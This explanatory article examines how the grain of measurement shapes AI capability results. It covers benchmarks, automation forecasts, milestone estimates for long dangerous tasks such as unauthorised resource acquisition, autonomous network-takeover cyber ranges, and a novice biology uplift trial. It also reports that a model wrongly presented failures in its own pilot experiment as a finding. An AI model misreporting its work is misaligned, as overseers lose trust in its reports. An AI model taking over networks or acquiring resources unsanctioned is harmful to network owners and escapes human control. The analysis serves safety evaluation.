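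The agreement between the three measures would be stronger evidence if they did not all lean towards programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train models on the results. Lewis adds that the general index gained many reasoning benchmarks in 2024, just as reasoning models appeared, and that these newer benchmarks separate models more sharply than the old ones. WeirdML is consistent with both accounts. It is a single test whose contents did not shift in this way, but it also allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would have been hard to detect.

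Comparing the old and new models only on benchmarks that predate both would be one way to separate the two explanations. For now, the evidence supports a real speed-up on programming and mathematics tests in 2024, about when developers changed how they trained models. The size of the speed-up is much less certain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports an acceleration of 90% on the general index and 40% on METR's horizon, but neither figure measures the acceleration of AI in general.

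### Measuring unevenness

Researchers call a model *jagged* if it is strong in some areas and weak in others that people find no harder. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, proposed a way to measure this at Google DeepMind. For each task i, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation. They cap the result, z_i, at a limit such as 3 in either direction, so that one extreme score doesn't dominate. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these values over N tasks,

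J = √( Σ(z_i − z̄)² / N ),

where z̄ is their mean. A model that is equally far above or below people on every task has a J of 0.

They illustrated the index with a mathematics contest and a test of visual puzzles.

| Model | Mathematics (z) | Visual reasoning (z) | Mean | Jaggedness (J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

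Gemini became smoother on these two tests because it improved more on the puzzles than on the contest. Gemini 3 Pro scored 14.25 out of 15 on the contest, which left little room for a larger gain in mathematics. A perfect score would have given a z of only 2.50 and, with the same puzzle score, a J of 1.02, still well below the earlier 1.50. A harder contest might have shown its lead in mathematics growing.

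The index also depends on grain size. If an evaluator merged the two tests into one "reasoning" category, J would be 0 for both models. If the evaluator split mathematics into three subskills and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 on each, J would fall from 1.50 to 1.30 and the mean would rise from 0.49 to 1.24, even though the model had not changed. Morris and colleagues warn that too few categories can hide important strengths and weaknesses, while too many are hard to take in. They note that theories of human cognition offer a manageable ten to twenty broad abilities, while a European list of occupational skills has about 14,000 entries. The shorter list suits a summary for users, but someone choosing a model for a particular job may need a category it leaves out.

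## What work AI can do: occupations, tasks or whole projects

Forecasters of automation also had to decide how finely to divide work, and their choice changed the result about fivefold. Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013) put 47% of US employment at high risk of automation. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), by Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, put the share at 9%. Both papers counted a job as high-risk if its estimated probability of automation was above 70%. But Frey and Osborne gave everyone in an occupation the same probability, while Arntz and colleagues estimated one for each worker.

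Frey and Osborne took 702 occupations from O*NET, a US government database that describes what each occupation involves. Machine-learning researchers helped them label 70 of these by hand as automatable or not. They scored every occupation on nine things they expected machines to do badly, such as work needing finger dexterity, originality or persuasion. They then trained a Gaussian process classifier, which gives similar probabilities to occupations with similar scores, on the 70 labeled occupations and used it to estimate how likely each of the 702 was to be automatable.

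Arntz and colleagues used an OECD survey in which adults report what they do at work. They gave each American respondent Frey and Osborne's probability of automation for that person's occupation and estimated how it varied with the tasks people reported and with traits such as education. They used this relationship to predict a probability for each worker, first in the United States and then in other countries. Across 21 countries, they classed an average of 9% of jobs as automatable, ranging from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria.

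Bookkeeping clerks show why the finer grain matters. Frey and Osborne gave the occupation a 98% chance of automation, so every clerk counted as high-risk. In the survey, only 24% of these clerks did their job without group work or face-to-face contact.

Variation within occupations can move workers across the 70% cut-off in either direction, so it can't explain the whole fall from 47% to 9%. Frey and Osborne's probabilities were mostly very high or very low, while the workers' predicted probabilities were mostly in the middle. Suppose half of all workers are in occupations rated 90% and half in occupations rated 10%, so 50% count as high-risk. If reported tasks explain a quarter of the variation in these ratings, a regression gives individual probabilities that still average 50%, but with a standard deviation of 20 points instead of 40. If those probabilities are roughly normally distributed,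 only 16% of workers are above the cut-off. This happens whether the unexplained variation comes from real differences in people's work or from things the survey didn't ask about, so some of the fall to 9% may come from limited data.

The share of jobs counted as high-risk also depends on the cut-off. Center for Jobs summarises a later OECD estimate, also based on individual workers, that put 14% of jobs in 32 countries at 70% risk or more and another 32% between 50% and 70%. A 50% cut-off would raise the high-risk share to 46%, almost the same as Frey and Osborne's.

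It is too early to judge either forecast. Frey and Osborne wrote of "a decade or two", which could run until 2033, and ZEW's *Digitisation Challenges Far Fewer Jobs in the OECD Than Expected* gives two decades for the 9%. Both figures describe what machines could technically do, not how many people would lose their jobs. American employers had about 20 million more people on their payrolls in 2023 than in 2013, so the 47% did not turn into job losses within ten years. This doesn't confirm the 9%, since employers may keep people in jobs that a machine could do.

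Frey and Osborne treated originality and social skills as barriers to automation, and gave editors and graphic designers less than a one-in-ten chance of being automated. But writing and image-making were among the first things generative AI did well. Arntz and colleagues divided jobs more finely, but this didn't correct the mistake about which tasks are hard to automate, because they fitted their model to Frey and Osborne's probabilities.

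### One task or a complete project

Evaluators can now give a model the work and judge what it produces. GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, tests models on separate tasks from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work. A professional in the same field compares the model's output with a human expert's, without knowing which is which, and picks the better one or calls a tie. The score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties.

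GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 13.7% on GDPval, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. The best model at GDPval's release scored just under 50%. In updated results from 2026, several models scored above 50%, and the best reached roughly 74%. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for that model, does not include a GDPval result. It reports other tests of professional work, including AutomationBench, on which Astra scored 41.4%.

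The Remote Labor Index tests AI on complete freelance projects. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the index has 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each. Evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) reported that the best agent at launch automated 2.5% of projects. The paper also rated agents on an Elo scale, which ranks competitors by paired comparisons, and those ratings showed steady progress. New agents can produce better work than their predecessors even when almost none of it is good enough to replace a professional's.

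In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%, up from a previous record of 4.17%. With 240 projects, the 95% margin of error on 16.1% is about 5 points, so the improvement was much larger than chance would explain. Some of it may come from stronger scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, which the new models also had, according to Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

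| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as one item | A professional task | A complete freelance project |
| Average human time | About 7 hours | More than 25 hours |
| Typical output | Documents, slides, spreadsheets | 3D models, video, audio, architecture, web apps |
| Who judges | Professionals in the same occupation | Evaluators at the Center for AI Safety |
| Best 2026 result given above | About 74% | 16.1% |

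### How much of the gap comes from grain size

A model can match professionals on most tasks and still fail most projects if a project succeeds only when every task in it does. If a project has six parts and the model does each acceptably 74% of the time, independently of the others, it completes 16% of projects. This is close to the Remote Labor Index result only by coincidence, since the 74% comes from a different model than that result and measures how often the model won or tied, not how often its work was acceptable.

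The reasons evaluators gave for failures also suggest that the need to get every part right only partly explains why projects fail. In the launch results, they attributed 45.6% of failures to poor quality and 35.7% to incomplete work, with some overlap. Incomplete work fits the idea that one missing part can spoil a project, but a 3D model or an animation that looks amateurish throughout would fail at any grain size.

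METR's figure for its own tasks is a 1.8-fold rise in the odds of failure with each doubling of the time a human needs. At that rate, going from 7 hours to 25, a little under two doublings, would lower a 74% success rate to about 49%. That leaves another 33 points of the gap to explain, which suggests that the kind of work matters as well as its length. The estimate is rough because it assumes that software results carry over to design and office work, and that a GDPval win rate behaves like a success rate.

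Scores can differ just as much between benchmarks with a similar grain. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5% on APEX-Agents, whose tasks take professionals in banking, law and consulting several hours. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) report in *GDPx* that the best model scores 12% on their benchmark of professional work. They chose fields in which they expect the most advanced AI to be most valuable, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and excluded government, real estate and insurance. The benchmarks may also differ in how strictly they grade, but because their grain is similar, a move from tasks to whole projects cannot explain the 63-point difference.

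The grading rule can change which model leads on the same tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored the results of AA-Briefcase, a test of office work in complex projects, in several ways. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest Elo rating for presentation, but it met only 42% of the rubric, while Fable 5 met 56%. Fable 5 also led on analytical quality by 172 Elo points, so it should win about 73% of direct comparisons on that measure.

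Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* makes a similar change to GDPval itself. It uses the 220 public tasks but ranks models by blind comparisons of their outputs. Its ratings show which model does better work, whereas OpenAI's version also shows how often that work matches an expert's.

To isolate the effect of grain size, evaluators would have to divide the Remote Labor Index projects into parts and have the same people judge the parts and the whole. Using projects from a narrower field would also help, because the results then couldn't reflect differences between fields such as data science, animation and architecture. Hughes and Alexander (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects*, built 40 complete projects because existing benchmarks mostly test the separate skills such projects require. Most recent models did well on structured tasks, but success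 at completing whole projects varied considerably between models.

A complete project is only part of a job. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents and judged their tasks too well-defined and self-contained for a high score to imply that AI could automate a whole profession. A freelance designer, for example, also has to find clients, work out what they want and respond when they change their minds.

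### Equal on an index, 17 points apart at work

Epoch AI's tests of models on its own work include more of this context. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round in *The Epoch Brief*. That round had 11 tasks in five areas, from graphic design to data-centre research. Each model got roughly the information a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

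In the November round, Hong found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's tasks, 17 points less than Claude Fable 5.2, although the two models roughly tie on the general index. No model met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

The gap is good evidence that a tie on a broad index doesn't imply equal usefulness at a particular organisation. It is weaker evidence about work in general, because the test covers one employer and has only 11 tasks, so a single task can move the average by up to 9 points.

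The finding that no model passed any task also depends on which tasks were chosen. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If evaluators remove tasks once models can do them, the remaining tasks will always make models look unready for the job. The result covers work that is still difficult for models and leaves out some that AI has already taken over.

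The rubric average has the opposite problem, since a model may earn most of its points on the easier items. In October, GPT-6 Astra planned and ran a pilot experiment but gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. Most of its work may have been usable, but it wrongly reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

### Reorganising jobs around AI

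One reply to these results is that AI can change a job without doing all of it. Employers can give a model the tasks it does well and leave the rest to people. When GDPval came out, OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, said workers could hand some of their tasks to AI and spend the time on more valuable ones. Import AI (2026) raises the wider question of whether AI's capabilities or people's comparative advantage will expand faster.

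The reply is right that a low automation rate can still be economically important. Suppose a worker always tries the AI first and redoes the work by hand if the result is unusable. Let p be the share of results that are usable and c the time needed to check one, as a fraction of the time needed to do the work by hand. The expected time is then

c + (1 − p),

compared with 1 for doing everything by hand. The worker saves time whenever c is less than p. At Fable 5's 16.1% on the Remote Labor Index, trying the AI first on a 25-hour project would save time on average if checking took less than about four hours. This ignores the cost of running the model, but it also assumes that the worker can salvage nothing from a failed attempt.

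Much depends on how easily people can spot mistakes. A cluttered chart is obvious, but someone who read only the written findings could easily miss the error in Astra's pilot experiment. Models may not help much with checking either, because Hong found that they preferred their own output to better human work.

Failure on whole projects still matters after work is reorganised, because someone has to divide up the work, check the parts and put them together. A company that wants to remove people from the process entirely should look at the success rate for whole projects, while one that wants to assist its staff will find task results more useful, provided it also measures the time spent checking and correcting.

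The same reply makes the 9% figure less reassuring. Arntz and colleagues took each worker's mix of tasks as given, but employers can change it. If ten bookkeepers each spend a fifth of their time with clients, a firm could give all the client work to two of them and automate the rest, even though none of the ten original jobs was fully automatable.

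## Long dangerous tasks: scoring milestones or complete runs

A company considering handing whole projects to AI can wait until the success rate is high. But for a dangerous project, such as an agent setting up its own servers and acquiring resources without permission, a success rate of one in 1,000 may already be too high, so evaluators have to estimate very small probabilities.

Evaluators can measure an agent's success rate on a long task directly by running the whole task many times and counting the successes. But an agent with a true success rate of one in 1,000 will fail 100 runs in a row about 90% of the time. After 100 failures, the evaluator can say with 97.5% confidence only that the rate is below 3.6%. A single run can take hours, so thousands of runs are impractical. Evaluators therefore divide such tasks into *milestones*, intermediate steps that they can test and score separately.

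### Multiplying the success rates

Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues (2024) introduced the milestone method in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. It assumes that an agent can complete the task only by passing every milestone in a fixed order. The chance of completing a task with k milestones is then

P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(M_k | M_(k−1)),

where P(M₂ | M₁) is the chance that an agent that has passed the first milestone also passes the second. To estimate each factor, the evaluators put the agent in a prepared state, in which a human-written solution has already taken care of the earlier milestones, and run it several times from there.

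Suppose a task has two milestones and the agent passes each 5% of the time, so it completes the task once in 400 runs on average. In 100 complete runs, about 95 fail at the first milestone and provide no data on the second, and there is a 78% chance that none succeeds. If the evaluators instead run the agent 100 times at each milestone and multiply the two pass rates, the chance of a zero estimate is only about 1%. The standard error of the estimated completion rate falls from 0.50 to 0.16 percentage points. The two methods use similar resources, because each milestone run covers only part of the task.

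### Checking the estimates against complete runs

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested the method on ten tasks that involved running code and solving logic and mathematics problems. Most were easy enough that complete successes were common. Each step depended on the one before, which should suit the method. For each task, GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5 made 100 complete runs and 100 runs at each milestone. Runs at later milestones started from states the model had reached in its own successful runs, rather than from a human-written solution.

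The researchers graded the complete runs in two ways. The strict grade required the right answer at every milestone, in order, and at the end, while the other required only the right final answer. The table shows five of the tasks and the average for all ten.

| Task | Milestones | Milestone estimate | Complete runs, strict grade | Complete runs, final answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatedly doubling a number | 8 | 95% | 96% | 96% |
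| Analysing a sales table | 2 | 77% | 73% | 95% |
| Calculating quantities of freon | 2 | 56% | 58% | 91% |
| Following puzzles through a set of folders | 5 | 39% | 46% | 79% |
| Modifying a program twice | 2 | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |
| Average of all ten tasks | | 44% | 46% | 58% |

The estimates match the strict grade well, with only one task's success rate outside its 97.5% interval. When only the final answer counted, seven of the ten success rates were above their intervals and the other three were within them. Two of the seven were less than two percentage points too high, which is within the sampling error of 100 runs, but several others were far above their intervals.

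The estimates are too low because the milestones describe only one way to do the task. On the freon task, about a third of all runs reached the right final answer without giving the right intermediate answers in order. Højmark and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as tasks become more complex. Someone debugging a large program, for example, can often start with any of several bugs. For a dangerous task, underestimating a model's ability is worse than overestimating it, and whether the model succeeds matters more than which steps it takes.

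The estimate also depends on the state from which each milestone starts. On the task of modifying a program, the milestone estimate was 0.1%, although the agent met the strict grade in 1% of its complete runs. Only seven of the 100 runs had passed the first milestone, and their poor solutions made the second milestone harder. When the researchers restarted the second milestone from a human-written solution, the estimate rose to 4.3%, well above the rate in complete runs.

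Phuong and colleagues had a fallback for milestones that an agent never passes. At each step the model proposes several continuations, and a human expert goes through them from most to least probable and picks the first that seems to make progress. Picking the i-th one multiplies the estimated chance of success by 1/(i(i + 1)).

Even a first choice therefore halves the estimate, although almost any continuation might have worked. On the doubling task, the agent succeeded 96% of the time, but the expert method gave an estimate of 0.4%, the result of eight halvings. An evaluator could lower the estimate further by adding trivial steps. Across the ten tasks, Højmark and colleagues found little relationship between these estimates and the actual success rates.

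### What a failure erases

Both methods estimate the chance that a single run succeeds, but an agent at large may be able to try many times. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) show that the risk then depends on how much progress a failure destroys. Suppose an agent passes each of k milestones with probability p and has B attempts, where an attempt is one try at one milestone. If every failure sends it back to the start, the chance that it completes the task is approximately

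Bp^k.

If it keeps every milestone it has passed, the chance is approximately

(Bp)^k / k!.

In the first case the agent needs k successes in a row. A given run of k attempts succeeds with probability p^k, like a multi-token answer in the arithmetic example, and such a run can begin at about B places. In the second case the k successes can come anywhere among the B attempts, and there are about B^k/k! ways to choose their positions.

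Both formulas assume many attempts and a small total risk, and the second also assumes a small Bp. The table therefore gives exact values for four milestones that the agent passes 1% of the time.

| Attempts | Every failure sends the agent back to the start | The agent keeps its progress |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 14 million | 1 in 500,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 1 million | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 99% |

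(At 100 attempts Bp is 1, and the second formula would give 4.2%.) The milestone method would give the same estimate for both columns, one success in 100 million uninterrupted runs. But after 100 attempts, an agent that keeps its progress is about 19,000 times as likely to have finished as one that loses it.

Many real tasks fall between the two columns. With one checkpoint after the second milestone, the risk after 100 attempts is at most one in 21,000, still nearly 50 times the risk without a checkpoint. An agent writing software usually keeps its files after a mistake, so its task is close to the right-hand column, while the task of an agent that loses its access whenever it makes a mistake is closer to the left-hand one.

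### What forty failures can rule out

Phuong and colleagues' task "Implement paper" had four milestones. Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone. From these 40 failures, the researchers calculated a 97.5% upper bound of less than one in 2,700 on the chance of completing the task in a single run.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call such a record a clean sheet. They asked how many attempts it could cover if they required 97.5% confidence that the chance of completing the task was below 1%. Forty failures don't show that the agent can never pass a milestone, because an agent that passed each one 8.8% of the time would still produce a clean sheet in 2.5% of evaluations.

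If every failure sends the agent back to the start, its chance of finishing within B attempts is at most (B − 3)p⁴. With p at 8.8%, this stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. A computer-assisted proof extends the limit to 185 by bounding the exact probabilities for every combination of success rates that the record allows. If the agent keeps its progress, the same record guarantees a chance below 1% for only up to 10 attempts. In that case, an agent with an 8.8% chance at each milestone would have a more than 99.9% chance of finishing within 169 attempts.

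The amount of testing needed can also differ enormously. For a task with four milestones, the researchers calculated that certifying a risk below one in 10,000 over a million attempts would take about 1,200 failures if failures erase all progress and 16 million if they erase none.

The number of milestones also has a large effect. Suppose an evaluator has 40 failures, spread evenly over the milestones, and again calculates a 97.5% upper confidence bound on the success rate for a single complete run.

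| Milestones | Failures at each | Highest success rate for one complete run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the whole task) | 40 | 1 in 11 |
| 2 | 20 | 1 in 129 |
| 4 | 10 | 1 in 16,600 |
| 8 | 5 | 1 in 276 million |

The evaluator would need about 61,000 failed complete runs to reach the same bound as with four milestones. Dividing the task more finely makes the agent look much safer with no extra runs, because the calculation assumes that the chances of passing each milestone can be multiplied together.

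Success at one milestone may not be independent of success at the others. Suppose an agent finds the right approach in 8.8% of attempts and then passes every milestone, and otherwise passes none. Its success rate is 8.8% on each milestone tested separately, and also 8.8% on the whole task. Multiplying the rates for four milestones would underestimate its success rate on the whole task by a factor of about 1,500.

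Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the agent's chance of passing the next milestone in a real campaign is never higher than it was in the tests, whatever has happened before, and that the agent has no other route to the goal. Testing from prepared states can't check either assumption. The states an agent reaches by itself may be easier for it than the prepared ones, for example because it remembers how it got there, and it may learn from its failed attempts.

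Højmark's team found that alternative routes were common and that changing the starting state changed the estimate, which gives reason to doubt both conditions. The limits of 169 and 10 attempts therefore follow from the model but haven't been established for Gemini. Milestone tests are more dependable for finding where an agent gets stuck than for putting an upper limit on the risk.

### How far an attack gets, and whether it finishes

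Evaluators can avoid prepared states by starting every run at the beginning and recording how far the model gets. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports such results for a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network that the model tries to take over. The range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours.

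The institute, a government body, reports both the average number of steps a model completes and the number of runs in which it completes all 32. With a budget of 10 million tokens per run, the average rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. With 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged 16. None of these runs completed all 32 steps. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps with 100 million tokens and finished 3 of its 10 runs, the first complete runs by any model.

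A month later, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10.

When models gained the capability depends on which of these measures defines it. If the threshold is completing half the steps on average, Opus 4.6 reached it in February 2026. If it is completing a single full run, models reached it in April, and if it is completing more than half of all runs, they reached it in May. The average had been rising since 2024, but no model completed a run until April, after which the number of complete runs climbed quickly.

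Tests of separate skills give an even earlier date. In capture-the-flag exercises, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a single target. No model had completed an expert-level exercise before April 2025, but a year later Mythos Preview completed 73% of them. By May 2026 it also solved the six longest tasks in the institute's suite of narrow tests on every attempt, while its newer version still failed 4 of 10 runs on the range.

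Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps in April across complete and incomplete runs. Its three complete runs totaled 96 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average of 16. Most of the increase from 16 to 22 therefore came from the complete runs.

The change from 0 to 3 complete runs out of 10 is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the two models were equally likely to finish a run, all three successes would still come from Mythos Preview about one time in ten. A score of 0 out of 10 doesn't show that Opus 4.6 couldn't finish, because a model with a 5% success rate would fail ten times in a row 60% of the time. With 50 independent runs, that model would have a 92% chance of at least one success. The steady rise in the average is better evidence that the models were improving, and better evidence that they could finish the range comes from the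 6 complete runs in May.

Counting steps is also more useful for comparing models that rarely or never finish. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out less than seven months earlier. Opus 4.5 had never finished the range, so counting complete runs could not have shown that GLM-5.2 had reached its level.

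A failed run can also mislead if people assume the model failed at the skill the test focuses on. The "Cooling Tower" cyber range tests attacks on industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview never finished it, but it got stuck in the part that involves ordinary office computers, so the AI Security Institute warned that the result didn't necessarily show a weakness at attacking industrial systems. The newer version finished 3 of 10 runs.

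### A harder range

The institute then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls than "The Last Ones" and no planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, whose twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated infrastructure problem.

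This is much stronger statistical evidence than 3 runs out of 10. A model that finished 70% of its runs would complete 12 in a row only about once in 72 tries. Because the Astra models completed every run, they also have the maximum average number of steps, so the two measures agree. The measures could still differ for GPT-5.6 Sol, which completed no runs but could have stopped anywhere from the first obstacle to just before the end. Counting only complete runs may therefore miss a good deal of progress by the earlier model.

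Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error gave the model a head start, which makes these complete runs a little like milestone tests that begin from a prepared state. OpenAI's models ran with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results don't show what a user of the public version could do. In "The Last Ones" and "Cooling Tower", the attacker has access to the network from the start, so even a complete run covers only the later part of a real attack.

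None of the three ranges had a security team trying to stop the attack. A model there can make a mistake and carry on, while a real defender who notices the mistake may shut the attacker out. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* distinguishes between an agent that keeps its progress and one that has to start again. The ranges are closer to the first case, whereas an attacker facing a well-defended company is closer to the second. The complete runs are good evidence that recent models can take over networks like these when nobody is watching. The AI Security Institute said in April that it planned to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks, which would directly test the case where the agent has to start again.

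## AI help for laboratory novices: one combined outcome or separate tasks

AI can also contribute to a dangerous project by advising a person who does the physical work. Researchers measure how much the advice helps by running randomized trials that compare people who have AI with similar people who don't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory.

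The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and AI models. The AI group had the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the classifiers that screen for dangerous requests switched off. The internet-only group had search engines, videos and textbooks, but network filters blocked AI tools. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before assignment.

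Participants then worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions for reaching them. Three "core" tasks represented the main steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. These were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The other two tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, as a warm-up, and measuring RNA. The staff who graded the samples did not know which participants had used AI.

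The primary outcome, which researchers choose in advance as the main test of a trial, required a participant to complete all three core tasks. Five of the 76 people in the internet group did so (6.6%), as did four of the 77 in the AI group (5.2%). The difference was −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −9.9 to 6.9 (p = 0.76).

### The same trial, task by task

The table gives the success rates for each task and their ratio, with 95% intervals. A ratio above 1 favours the AI group. The last column gives the same ratio for a milestone, a measure of partial progress that the researchers also chose in advance.

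| Outcome | Internet only | With AI | Ratio for success | Ratio for milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) | 1.17 (0.95–1.46) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) | 1.21 (0.71–2.06) |
| Producing a virus (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) | 0.99 (0.44–2.19) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) | 1.97 (0.87–4.55) |
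| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) | |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but every interval includes 1, the ratio that would mean no difference. The difference came closest to statistical significance for growing cells (p = 0.059), and the AI group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner on average (95% interval 1 to 11 days). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group and 63% of the internet group succeeded at this task, a ratio of 1.28 (1.02–1.63).

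In the AI group, 14 people completed the task but only 10 passed the virus milestone. At least four therefore finished without passing it, so it was not a true halfway point. Højmark and colleagues found the same problem when they scored AI agents on milestones.

Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the steps within a task follow one another and a lead at an early step tends to carry over to later ones. In a model that accounted for this order, the probability that AI users tended to get further ranged from 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

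After seeing the results, the researchers fitted a Bayesian model that pooled all five tasks and allowed for differences in participants' skill. In this model, AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by an estimated 1.42 (95% interval 0.74–2.62). For completing all three core tasks, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69–2.35), even though the AI group had done slightly worse. This estimate is above 1 because the researchers assumed that AI has similar effects on different tasks, so the AI group's better results at growing cells raised the estimate for the whole sequence. The results for assembling DNA give some reason to doubt that assumption.

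### What a trial of this size can detect

A combined outcome can hide moderate gains. Suppose AI raises the success rate on each of three tasks from 40% to 50%, and success on each task is independent of the others. The share of people who complete all three then rises from 0.4³ = 6.4% to 0.5³ = 12.5%.

The success rate nearly doubles, but in groups of 76 and 77, only about five people would succeed without AI and about ten with it. If exactly five succeeded without AI, at least 13 would have to succeed with it to reach p < 0.05 on the trial's one-sided Fisher's exact test.

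The *power* of a trial is its chance of finding a statistically significant effect when the effect is real. Adding up the probabilities of all the significant results gives a power of about 26%, so the trial would miss this near-doubling about three times out of four. A common approximation is more generous. The difference is 0.061 and its standard error is about 0.047, so the power is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds

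1.645 − 0.061/0.047 ≈ 0.35,

which is about 36%. Hong and colleagues also give 36% as the trial's power to detect a doubling of the odds of success. A trial would need roughly 300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 6.4% to 12.5%.

The average number of tasks each person completes would be a better outcome to measure than the conjunction. In this example it rises from 1.2 to 1.5, and the trial would have about 70% power to detect that rise with the same people and the same results. The conjunction loses information because it counts someone who completes two tasks the same as someone who completes none. Looking at a single task wouldn't help, because the trial would still have only about 76 people per group and would use one result from each. Its power to detect a rise from 40% to 50% on that task would be just under 30%.

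The average loses some of this advantage if the same people tend to succeed at every task. With a correlation of 0.4 between tasks, its statistical power falls to about 50%. Success was clustered this way in the real trial. Given the success rate on each task, only 1.2% of the internet group and 1.9% of the AI group would have completed all three core tasks if the tasks had been independent, but 6.6% and 5.2% did. This is partly because participants couldn't attempt the virus task until they had succeeded at growing cells.

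A real gain in growing cells would barely have changed the combined outcome, because more than half of each group managed that task and most people did not get past the other two. In the example, if AI helps with only one of the three tasks, the combined rate rises from 6.4% to 8%, and the power to detect that increase is under 10%.

The researchers had planned for a much larger effect. Their pilot work suggested that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, and about 75 people per group would have given 90% power to detect that difference. But novices in both groups found assembling DNA and producing a virus much harder than expected.

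### The case for the combined outcome

The better results at growing cells are weak evidence by themselves. The trial compared the groups on four secondary tasks without correcting for multiple comparisons, on the grounds that each task reflects a distinct skill. If AI had no effect on any of them and the results were independent, there would be up to a 22% chance of at least one p-value of 0.059 or lower.

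*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns against reading too much into marginal results and sets a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims. The p-value for people who attended nearly every session (p = 0.025) is also well above that level. The pooled model avoids picking out one favourable task, but the researchers designed it after the primary result came out null.

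The combined outcome also reflects the danger better. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, explains that the researchers chose this outcome because anyone who fails one core task can't build the virus. Someone who gets better at growing cells but still can't assemble DNA is no closer to building it, yet an average across the tasks would count that improvement as progress towards a dangerous ability.

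The null result is good evidence against a very large effect, because the interval for the difference ends at 6.9 points, far below the 21.6 points the researchers had planned for. But the interval still includes the example's rise of 6.1 points, so the trial can't exclude a doubling.

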